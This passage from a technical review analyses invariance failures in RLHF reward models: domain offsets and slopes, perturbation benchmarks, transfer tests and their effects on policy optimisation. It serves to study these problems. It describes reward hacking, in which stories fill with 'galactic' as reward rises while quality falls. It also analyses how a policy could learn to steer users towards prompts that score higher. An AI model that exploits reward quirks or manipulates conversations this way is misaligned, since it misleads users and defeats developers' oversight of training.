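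### Equal accuracy on unequal scales

A reward model can also be equally accurate in two domains and fail every test of invariance. In this invented example, the better answer always leads by one unit of quality:

| Domain | Average score | Average lead of the better answer | Spread of the error in that lead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3 + 2q | 2 | 2 | 84% |
| Chat | q | 1 | 1 | 84% |

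Accuracy depends on the ratio of the lead to its error, which is 1 in both rows, so accuracy is the same in code and chat. But the slopes, offsets and error spreads all differ, and an answer with a quality of 1 scores 5 on average in code and 1 in chat.

### Measurement invariance and predictive invariance

Accuracy is a rough measure of how well scores predict labels. Psychometricians distinguish such predictions from measurement. While measurement invariance concerns people with the same trait, predictive invariance concerns people with the same score, who should have the same average outcome, such as grades in college, whatever their group. For a reward model, the corresponding condition is

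P(label | score gap, domain) = P(label | score gap)

The Bradley-Terry loss favors predictive invariance, which can conflict with measurement invariance when annotators are more consistent in one domain than in another. If two mathematics solutions differ in quality as much as two short stories do, a reward model can then predict the annotators' choices correctly in both domains only by giving the two pairs unequal score gaps, which violates metric invariance.

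The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved that both kinds of invariance can hold together only under restrictive conditions. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out what this means for comparing individuals. Suppose that scalar invariance holds, and set the average trait to 0 in group 0 and m in group 1. If two people have the same score, the one from group 1 has an expected trait that is higher by

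m × (1 − ω₁) + (ω₁ − ω₀) × (score − offset) / slope

where ω is the reliability of the score in each group, the share of its variance that comes from the trait.

If a reward model has a reliability of 0.8 in both domains and the average coding answer is one unit better than the average chat answer, the first term is 0.2 and the second is zero. A coding answer is expected to be 0.2 units better than a chat answer with the same score, even though the reward model scores both domains in the same way. With a reliability of 0.5, the difference would be 0.5 units. The difference arises because a high score is partly luck, and luck is a more likely explanation in the domain where good answers are rarer.

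The effect can be small in practice. Sočan reanalysed a resilience questionnaire for which scalar invariance fit well. The more educated group averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher on the trait, and reliability was 0.79 for that group and 0.84 for the less educated group. For people who score at the less educated group's average, the formula gives a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations in expected trait level between the two groups.

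A researcher who checks only a test's predictions can even look for measurement bias in the wrong direction. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, analysed results from 176 colleges and universities on the SAT, an American college admission test. On the mathematics part, Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same level of the underlying trait. By itself, this bias should make the test predict grades that are too low for Black students. Yet earlier studies had found that standardised tests predict grades that are too high for ethnic minorities.

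### Score levels in eight fields of study

Researchers have to compare the scores themselves to look for unequal offsets. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had eight reward models score abstracts of scientific papers from arXiv, an online archive. They used 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer was the paper's real abstract.

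Song and colleagues compare scores on texts from different fields. They present this as a test of fairness between demographic groups, defined by occupation, but it is closer to a test of invariance across domains. If the abstracts are equally good in every field and the slopes are equal, any difference in average scores is a difference in offsets.

For each of the eight reward models, scores differed significantly between fields in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs. But with 16,000 abstracts, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that field accounted for 3% to 18% of the variance in scores, with ArmoRM the lowest and a reward model based on Mistral the highest. For the Mistral-based model, a field's average score was typically almost half a within-field standard deviation from the overall average.

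Song and colleagues also measure the differences by dividing the largest gap between two fields by the average score. This doesn't work for scores with an arbitrary zero. If the average score is 1, a gap of 1 is 100% of it, but adding 9 to every score reduces that to 10%. One model's reported figure is −112% because its average score was negative. By this measure, the two reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench, Nemotron-4 340B and ArmoRM, had the smallest gaps, and Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are also fairer. But field accounted for 16% of the variance in Nemotron's scores, the second-largest share among the eight models.

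Song and colleagues assume the abstracts are equally good because experts wrote them all, but nobody rated them. An expert's abstract can still be a poor answer to the prompt, and fields have different customs. Mathematicians often write very short abstracts full of notation, while biologists tend to explain the background and the findings. If quality means usefulness to a well-informed reader, some of the score difference between fields could be impact (a real difference in quality) rather than bias.

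If two reward models measure the same quality and both have scalar invariance, their average scores must rise and fall together from field to field, even if quality differs between fields. Nemotron's averages correlated at 0.82 to 0.99 with those of five other reward models, but at −0.26 with ArmoRM's and −0.74 with Eurus-RM-7B's. Each average covers 2,000 abstracts, so sampling error can't plausibly explain a strong negative correlation. Either Nemotron and Eurus measure different qualities, or at least one of them lacks scalar invariance across these fields. The agreement among the other models doesn't show which explanation is right, because they may share a bias from similar training data. Rating some abstracts from every field on a common scale could help to decide between them.

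## Experiments that shift the prompts or the responses

Average scores in different fields are hard to compare because nobody knows whether the answers are equally good. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by rewording an answer without making it better or worse, so that any change in its score is bias. If they switch to different prompts and answers instead, quality may change too, and bias is again mixed with impact, the real difference in quality.

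Most of these experiments record which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, or by how much. Suppose that researchers translate both answers from English into French and that the translation preserves their quality. Apart from error, the gap between the scores is

before: slope(English) × (q₁ − q₂)

after: slope(French) × (q₁ − q₂)

The offsets cancel, as in any comparison of answers to one prompt. So if accuracy falls, the slope is flatter, the errors are larger, or the score reflects something other than quality.

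### Early experiments

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. They translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average difference between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices were right.

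| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the texts. The higher calibration error is a failure of predictive invariance, because a given score gap no longer meant the same chance of agreeing with people. Both results depend on the assumption that machine translation didn't change which summary was better. In another test, LeVine and colleagues replaced more and more of the words at random. Accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompt was completely random, an early sign that scores can depend very little on the prompt.

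A year later, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a final layer that outputs a score. An implicit one is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its score is

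β × log(probability of the answer after training / probability before)

where β is a constant. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on one dataset and tested them on five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is about even. On the other datasets it won over 90% of the time, and the implicit models had a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

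Those datasets differed in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. To change the answers, they kept the prompts and used answers from a different language model. The explicit model did better in both tests. Neither test controlled for how much the responses differed from one another in quality, which may have been more or less than in the original data.

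### Changes that should make no difference

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a reason for the gap. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answer was always one of four that expressed agreement, and the rejected answer was always one of four that expressed disagreement. They then tested the models on paraphrases of these eight answers. The explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the answers that expressed disagreement when they were paraphrased.

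The two kinds of score respond differently to training. An explicit score depends on the network's internal state at the end of the answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings, while an implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of another with the same meaning. In this experiment, the implicit score rose with agreement for one set of wordings and fell with it for another, so it was measuring the wording, which is a failure of configural invariance.

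Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on general chat. The explicit models lost some accuracy on paraphrased or translated answers but were usually more accurate than the implicit ones. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better, so a reward model that is sensitive to wording doesn't necessarily do worse in a new domain. This limits what Lin and colleagues' result implies, because they had tested neither mathematics nor code.

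Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such changes in *Reward Auditor*, checking 26 reward models on chat, mathematics, code and safety prompts from RM-Bench. They made five kinds of change to the prompts and five to the answers, always changing both answers in a pair. For each pair, they calculated each model's confidence in the better answer, σ(score gap), before and after the change.

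To test whether an average drop in confidence could be due to chance, they flipped the signs of the individual drops at random many times and counted how often the result was at least as large. The test doesn't assume that the drops follow a normal distribution, which they often did not. The published chat results show how many reward models had a significant drop:

| What changed | Reward models affected, out of 26 |
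|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 |
| Prompt: a random username at the end | 12 |
| Prompt: a random web link at the end | 13 |
| Answers: longer and more detailed | 4 |
| Answers: Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Answers: synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Answers: translation | 22 |
| Answers: translation, expansion and Markdown | 11 |

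The username result is the clearest evidence of bias, because a meaningless name at the end of a prompt can't change how good the answers are. Changing the answers gives less clear evidence because it can also change their quality. A synonym can be slightly wrong, and a translation can lose a joke or hide an error. Expanding an answer can change its quality even more, which might explain why translation alone affected twice as many reward models as translation with expansion and formatting.

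These reward models may still reward longer answers, even though the number for longer answers is small. Both answers in each pair became longer, so a fixed bonus for length would mostly cancel out. To find such a bonus, researchers would have to lengthen only one answer in each pair without making it better.

Mathematics and code had far fewer significant drops than chat and safety. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, for example, was robust on code but not on safety. In invariance terms, an irrelevant feature of the prompt reduces the slope in one domain but not in another.

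However, a reward model can look robust because its confidence was low to begin with. Su and colleagues' results showed that code is hard on RM-Bench. If a reward model can barely tell good code from bad, its confidence in the better answer is already close to 50%, and typing errors can't lower it much further. The slope is then about the same before and after the change because it is near zero in both cases.

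The opposite can happen when score gaps are very large. A change that narrows the gap by one point lowers confidence from 73% to 50% if the gap was 1, but only from 99.8% to 99.3% if it was 6. Zang and colleagues divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops, which corrects for some of this but not necessarily all. A direct comparison of the score gaps would be easier to interpret.

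The results also depend on the benchmark. Mathematics prompts from RewardBench 2 exposed few weaknesses, though more than those from RM-Bench. Safety prompts from RewardBench 2 exposed far more. The contrast between objective and subjective domains therefore appears on both benchmarks, but its size is uncertain.

Drops in confidence were not closely related to changes in accuracy. The correlation ranged from −0.50 to 0.67 across combinations of domain and perturbation, and many values were close to zero. A score gap can shrink without changing sign, so an accuracy test can miss a change in slope.

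To test whether the drops matter in training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with small drops and five with large ones. They used each to train one language model on ordinary chat data and another on perturbed data, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The language model trained on perturbed data won less often when the reward model had larger drops (rank correlation −0.88). The correlation would probably be weaker across all 26 reward models, because these ten came from the two extremes.

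### Changes that should make a difference

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pass any test that changes only irrelevant details of the prompt, but it would fail a test in which the change makes a different answer the best one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of the second kind, with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in a set respond to the same request but differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a more specific prompt that the answer suits better than the other three do. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for a safety workshop for teenagers.

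Because the four answers stay the same, a fixed liking for some style can't raise a reward model's accuracy. Take any two answers, A and B. If the model always scores A higher, it is right on the prompt written for A and wrong on the one written for B, which gives exactly 50%. Picking the best of all four answers would give 25%. Of the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs:

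| Domain | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy at picking the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |
| Average | 70.0% | 49.2% |

An accuracy of 70% means the model often didn't adapt to the prompt. If it never got both prompts wrong for the same pair of answers, it got both right for 40% of the pairs and preferred the same answer under both prompts for the other 60%. For reasoning, the shares would be 32% and 68%.

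In terms of an invariance test, the weight on a feature such as formality should change here, because the prompts ask for different things. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, so differences in correctness shouldn't explain the low accuracy on reasoning prompts. They suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. If so, the answers in a set differ less in how well they suit a prompt, and even a fully invariant reward model would be less accurate on them than on chat. The safety prompts are all harmless requests that sound alarming, and Zhou and Li removed refusals, so the 73% doesn't apply to dangerous requests.

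The labels have weaknesses too. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and other language models checked them. People inspected only a random 20% of the sets. Some answers may suit another prompt just as well as the one they were written for.

RMGAP also tests whether rewording a prompt changes the rankings, which it should not. Each specific prompt comes in three wordings with the same meaning, so the quality of the answers stays constant. The Skywork model ranked all four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. A single swap counts as a failure, so some failures may be swaps between two answers with nearly equal scores.

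Mathematics and code were among the most robust domains in Reward Auditor, while reasoning was the hardest domain for explicit reward models in RMGAP. Both results, though they seem to conflict, would follow if scores for reasoning answers depend only weakly on the prompt. Typing errors in the prompt would then do little damage, but scores would also change little when the prompt asks for a different style.

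*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) gives this explanation some support. In its experiments, removing the question generally changed the scores of step-by-step solutions less than removing some of the reasoning did. Without the question, nobody can tell whether a solution solves the right problem, so a coherent solution to a different problem might score almost as well as a correct one. The result doesn't separate bias from impact, because removing reasoning steps makes a solution worse, so its score should change.

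### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Experiments on transfer make larger changes. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels the data for a larger one. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on the other two in the same category, without using any training data from those two. The paper calls the datasets "domains", but they are not kinds of task such as code or poetry.

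For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on the original labels. These results show how well preferences transfer when the small model's mistakes play no part. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies on the helpfulness datasets were:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
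| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On every dataset, the reward model trained on that dataset was the most accurate. On Anthropic Helpful, training on HelpSteer3 instead lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. Anthropic Helpful's labels can't fully explain the drop, since a reward model of the same size trained on them reached 72.6%.

Training on a different dataset with its original labels lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across both categories and two families of language model. Using the small model's labels in the simplest way lowered scores by another 1.2 points. A penalty that keeps the network's internal states close to their original values reduced the second drop to 0.2 points but left the first unchanged.

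In invariance terms, a failure to transfer has two main explanations. The annotators may have had different standards for a good answer, in which case the construct differs, or the reward model may have learned a cue that predicts preferences only in the source dataset. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart, because the prompts, answers, annotators and labelling rules all changed together. The differences in quality between the answers being compared also varied, which affects accuracy even without bias.

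Their figures on length show that a cue can favour the preferred answer in one dataset and the rejected answer in another. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets, but in only 43%, 38% and 34% in the harmlessness datasets. A reward model that learned from the first group to favour longer answers would be applying a misleading cue to the second, which is DIF on length. Within the helpfulness group, however, the percentages are nearly the same, so a preference for the longer answer can't explain the large losses in the table. Typical lengths do differ greatly, from 56 tokens (words or parts of words) for a preferred answer in Anthropic Helpful to 389 in HelpSteer3, and a reward model may not have been trained on answers as short as those in the new dataset.

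### Cues from the training data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for cues that are specific to a dataset. They trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM and did the same for Community Alignment. Each preference pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. Their measure of memorisation is

average probability of the right choice with the pair in training − average probability without it

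If the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.90 when the pair is in the training data, memorisation is 0.35. A high value means the reward model could learn the label but couldn't predict it from other people's choices. Verhoeven and colleagues then used 84 features of the answers, along with information about the users and conversations, to predict which pairs had high values.

In PRISM, the best predictor was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, which people also tended to prefer. When a user chose an answer from a less popular language model, the reward model usually got the pair wrong unless it had trained on that pair. This cue would be useless or misleading in a domain where other language models wrote the answers.

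In Community Alignment, information about the user was the second most important predictor. Memorisation was especially high for users with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or the topics they discussed, and they regard the recruitment round as an artefact of the dataset. But these users may have had different preferences, in which case the result would reflect a real difference between groups of annotators.

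The reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance. They usually predicted the user's choice correctly on unseen pairs when the user had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but when the user had chosen the simpler one, they often got it right only if they had trained on that pair. In PRISM, the most strongly memorised pairs included some in which the preferred answer was a single word. The models also easily predicted the user's choice when it was a compliant answer, but had to memorise the pairs in which the user had chosen a refusal.

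These patterns fit the results on transfer. A reward model can judge most pairs in a dataset correctly with a general preference for long, compliant answers. It memorizes the exceptions one by one, which doesn't help it on other data. The same model would make many more errors on tasks where short answers or refusals are often right.

This evidence is weaker than what an experiment that changes the answers themselves would provide. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment, and Verhoeven and colleagues describe the relationships as associations, not causes. Answer quality was also not held constant, so part of a popular language model's advantage may come from better answers rather than a recognisable style. Neither dataset tests mathematics or code, and each pair was left out of only five runs, so the estimates for individual pairs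 are noisy.

### Experiments that could reveal offsets

These experiments all compare answers to the same prompt, or parts of a single solution, so none of them can show that a reward model scores one domain too highly.

Rescoring the same answer under different prompts avoids this limit. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol, the reward model scores each answer under its own prompt, three paraphrases of that prompt, a generic instruction and prompts that belong to other answers. A paraphrase doesn't change the quality of the answer, so any consistent change in the score is a change in the offset. A prompt that belongs to another answer lowers the quality sharply, so the score should fall too. Running the comparison separately for code, chat and poetry would show how much the offset depends on wording in each domain. It would not show whether the offset is higher for code than for poetry,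 because no paraphrase turns a request for one into a request for the other.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also removed the differences in score level between prompts on two other tasks, using the same six reward models. On prompts with rules that a program can check, the share of selected answers that followed every rule fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, the selected summaries covered less of the important content for five of the six reward models. Differences in level between prompts therefore carried information about quality in both tasks, as they had for general requests. But each test covered only one kind of task and used its own criterion, so the tests would not detect a reward model that added, say, ten points to every summary's score.

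## What each failure of invariance does to RLHF

The harm from a failure of invariance depends on how the developer uses the scores, and on whether the domains differ in offset, in slope or in what counts as quality. Suppose a reward model adds ten points to the score of every summary. A developer who trains a language model on its scores may never notice, but one who keeps every answer that scores above 5 will get a dataset full of summaries, good and bad.

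### Offsets and slopes in the optimal policy

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and its starting version the reference policy. RLHF maximises the average score minus β × KL(policy, reference policy), where β is the price written τ earlier. As Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, note, this problem has a single solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

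Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls it the partition function. The proof is short, because the objective for any policy equals

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(policy, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy is π*, so no other policy does as well.

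Now write the score as c(x) + a × q, where c(x) is the prompt's offset and a is the domain's slope. The factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of Z(x), so it cancels:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(q / (β/a)) / Z′(x)

Z′(x) is the same sum without the offset. An offset of any size leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The slope a stays in the formula and has the same effect as training on quality itself with a penalty of β/a.

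With β = 0.1, a slope of 2 in code gives an effective penalty of 0.05, and a slope of 0.5 in chat gives 0.2. Take two answers that differ in quality by 0.1. Training multiplies the better answer's odds against the other by 7.4 in code but only by 1.6 in chat. If the quality of the reference policy's answers to each prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the optimal policy looks like this:

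| Domain | Slope | Effective penalty | Gain in average quality | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Chat | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The gain is four times larger in code, but the policy diverges sixteen times as much there. This is inefficient if a unit of quality is worth the same in both domains. A slope of 1.46 in each would keep the total divergence the same and raise the average gain from 0.125 to 0.146.

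Optimising too hard in one domain does more damage when the reward model is imperfect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) trained a language model on a Bradley-Terry reward model for 200 steps, once for clinical counselling and once for creative writing. In both tasks the reward kept rising while an outside benchmark rose and then fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end of the writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic". Each task had its own reward model and training run, so the experiment doesn't compare slopes. But if every domain has a point beyond which more optimisation makes answers worse, a joint run with unequal slopes could pass that point in code before chat answers had improved much.

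A shallow slope can be appropriate. Slopes depend partly on how consistently annotators chose, and if they disagreed about stories because their tastes differ, a developer may want only a weak push towards the majority's taste. A weak push is harder to justify when it results from careless labelling.

### When the wrong qualities count

No choice of β can fix a score that rewards the wrong qualities. Suppose the score is a × (q + b × f), where a is the slope, q is the answer's quality, and f is a feature, such as length, that shouldn't count in itself. Answer A has a quality of 1.0 and no f, while answer B has a quality of 0.6 and one unit of f. Before multiplying by the slope, A leads by 1.0 to 0.7 if b is 0.1 in code, but B leads by 1.1 to 1.0 if b is 0.5 in chat.

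Adding a constant to both scores or multiplying them by a positive number keeps B ahead. Best-of-N sampling will pick B over A, and training will raise the odds of B relative to A. A larger penalty shrinks this increase but doesn't reverse it.

Training can even lower average quality. If q and f have a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, the change in average quality is

(a/β) × (variance of q + b × covariance of q and f)

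When longer chat answers tend to be worse, the covariance is negative, and a large enough b makes the whole expression negative. A steeper slope then speeds up the decline. Different weights cause this kind of harm only if they are wrong for the domain.

### Policy gradients

Developers can't compute the optimal policy directly, because they can't sum over all possible answers. They approach it with policy gradient algorithms, which sample answers and adjust the policy's weights in the direction

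average of (score − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes answer y more likely. An offset adds c(x) times the average of these changes. That average is zero, because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to one and can't all rise together. Offsets therefore cancel on average even without a baseline, but they add noise to any finite sample. If a reward model adds ten points to code, a bad program that happens to be in the sample looks like something to encourage.

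Several algorithms remove the offset exactly by comparing a group of answers to the same prompt. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, give the usual formula for an answer's advantage, the number that replaces its score in the update:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that three answers have qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and that the score is 3 + 2q in code and 0.5q in chat. Ignoring ε, the calculation goes as follows:

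| Domain | Scores | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3, 5, 7 | −2, 0, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Chat | 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

GRPO thus removes both the offset and the slope. Other algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO and RLOO, subtract a mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the advantages these two compute differ only by a constant factor. With either, the code answers in the table have four times as much influence as the chat answers. Baldo and colleagues also left out the division.

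The slope cancels only if the developer normalises the score alone. If the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the score and then divides the result by its standard deviation, the slope still determines how much the penalty counts relative to quality. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise when all the scores are close together, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out.

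### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Developers usually stop training well before the policy reaches the optimum, so the speed of learning matters too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that reward variance limits this speed. Reward variance is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's answers to one prompt. If V is the average of this variance over the training prompts, policy gradient needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to raise the average reward by a fixed amount.

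Multiplying every score by a factor *a* multiplies V by *a*², while adding an offset doesn't change V. Suppose a developer trains either on code alone, where the slope is 2, or on chat alone, where it is 0.5, and the answers vary equally in quality. The reward variance is then 16 times larger in code, and the minimum training time is about 2.5 times longer in chat, other things being equal. Because this compares only lower bounds, the actual times could differ by more or less.

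Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They built one reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but with much smaller gaps, which is close to what a lower slope would produce. Its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models. The ordinary models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, but less accurate reward models raised the true reward significantly faster than the perfectly accurate one.

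After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one deliberately designed to have very low variance. Fast learning also didn't always last, because with longer training on the ordinary reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

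The training algorithm was RLOO, which doesn't remove differences in slope. The experiment compared reward models rather than domains, however, and in a comparison of domains the reward variance has several sources:

reward variance = a² × variance of quality + variance of the errors

A policy may therefore learn quickly in a domain because the slope is steep there, or because its answers vary a lot in quality. Errors also add to the variance, but the policy learns nothing useful from them.

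### Interference between domains

The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. Training on code therefore changes its answers in chat. Yu and colleagues work out the size of this effect for a small training step. If g and g′ are the gradients of the loss for two prompts, a step on the second prompt changes the loss on the first by about

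−(learning rate) × (weight of the second prompt) × (g · g′)

Training on the second prompt helps with the first if the product is positive and does harm if it is negative. If the algorithm doesn't normalise the scores, g′ includes the slope of its domain. Raising the slope in code from 0.5 to 2 would then quadruple whatever help or harm code does to chat. Yu and colleagues tested mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, and found that the total effect of other prompts was close to zero because substantial helpful and harmful effects nearly cancelled. A steeper slope in one domain could upset that balance.

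Their tests used checkable rewards, such as known solutions and program tests, and so did the other main experiments on joint training. These experiments show how domains interact when the scale of a learned score plays no part. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems, using GRPO:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
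|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

The order of the domains changed accuracy on logic by more than 23 points. Unequal slopes can't explain this, because GRPO normalised the rewards. So when a language model gets worse in one domain during RLHF, its developer can't conclude that the reward model lacks invariance.

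Normalising the rewards doesn't give every domain the same influence either. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained three language models with GRPO and measured the size of each task's gradients. The squared gradients for code were up to 15 times as large as those for a set of mathematics problems, and those for simple arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for harder mathematics. Despite its large gradients, code improved less in reward than most other tasks. Differences in advantages, average reward and answer length didn't explain the gradient imbalance.

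Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, blame the scale of the rewards. They trained on nine kinds of task, each with its own metric, and argue that the metrics with the highest variance have too much influence. Their correction, which also gives more weight to difficult problems, raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 62.2 to 63.0. The weighting for difficulty may account for some of this small gain. Standard GRPO also divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which should already remove a pure difference in scale.

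### Steering conversations towards high offsets

So far, we have assumed that the developer chooses the prompts. In a conversation, the policy's replies influence what the user writes next, and each prompt is the whole conversation up to that point. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) therefore models a conversation as a sequence of decisions in which the next state depends on the policy's reply and the user's unpredictable response.

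Take a conversation with two replies whose scores add up. The most that a policy can get from the second prompt, x₂, is β × log Z(x₂), the term that played no part in the choice of policy for a single prompt. The offset comes out of the logarithm:

β × log Z(x₂) = c(x₂) + β × log Z′(x₂)

The optimal probability of a first reply y₁ is then proportional to

π_ref(y₁ | x₁) × exp((r(x₁, y₁) + expected value of β × log Z(x₂)) / β)

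The first prompt's offset still cancels because it is the same for every first reply, but the second prompt's offset doesn't, because different first replies lead to different second prompts.

For example, suppose a user asks how to split the bills with two flatmates. The policy can give an answer of quality 1.0, or one of quality 0.9 that ends with an offer to write a program for the job. Half of the users accept the offer. Suppose also that the slope is 1, the second replies would be equally good, and the offset is 0.6 higher for coding prompts than for household advice. Making the offer then gains 0.3 points on average from the higher offset and loses 0.1 from the worse first answer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of making the offer by 7.4. If the offsets were equal, it would multiply them by 0.37.

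An offset can matter even when it is the same in every domain. If a developer adds up the scores of all the replies in a conversation, a high offset rewards the policy for prolonging the conversation, and a very negative offset rewards it for ending the conversation early. Averaging the scores instead removes this incentive, but not the incentive to change the subject.

The policy can gain from steering only if the algorithm gives earlier replies credit for later scores. *UserRL* (2025) does this in one variant, which credits each reply with the discounted rewards of the turns that follow. Baldo and colleagues did it in an experiment with simulated patients by averaging the scores of up to four replies and giving the whole conversation one advantage. Comparing conversations that start from the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because they can lead to different later prompts, and neither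 does dividing by a standard deviation. *SocialRL* (2026) uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the turns in a group of conversations, which removes an offset shared by all the turns but keeps any differences between them.

Most developers train on one reply at a time, with conversation histories from a fixed dataset, so the policy gets no reward for its effect on later prompts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call the incentive to influence future inputs hidden in such cases, and show that changing the training procedure can reveal it. In their tests, ordinary learning algorithms ignored a chance to make their future inputs easier. When the researchers trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the learners often took that chance. In a simulated news service, the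 same procedure made users' interests drift sooner and further. Developers select in a similar way when they compare several chatbots by their average reward in live conversations and build the next version on the winner.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether policies steer users towards prompts with high offsets. In the simulated counselling of Baldo and colleagues, the reward again kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The policy learned to ask questions that offered a choice of options, which influence what the patient writes next. But it also learned to ask them when training covered only one reply at a time, so steering is unlikely to be the main cause. All the conversations were also about mental health, so the policy had no other domain to steer towards.

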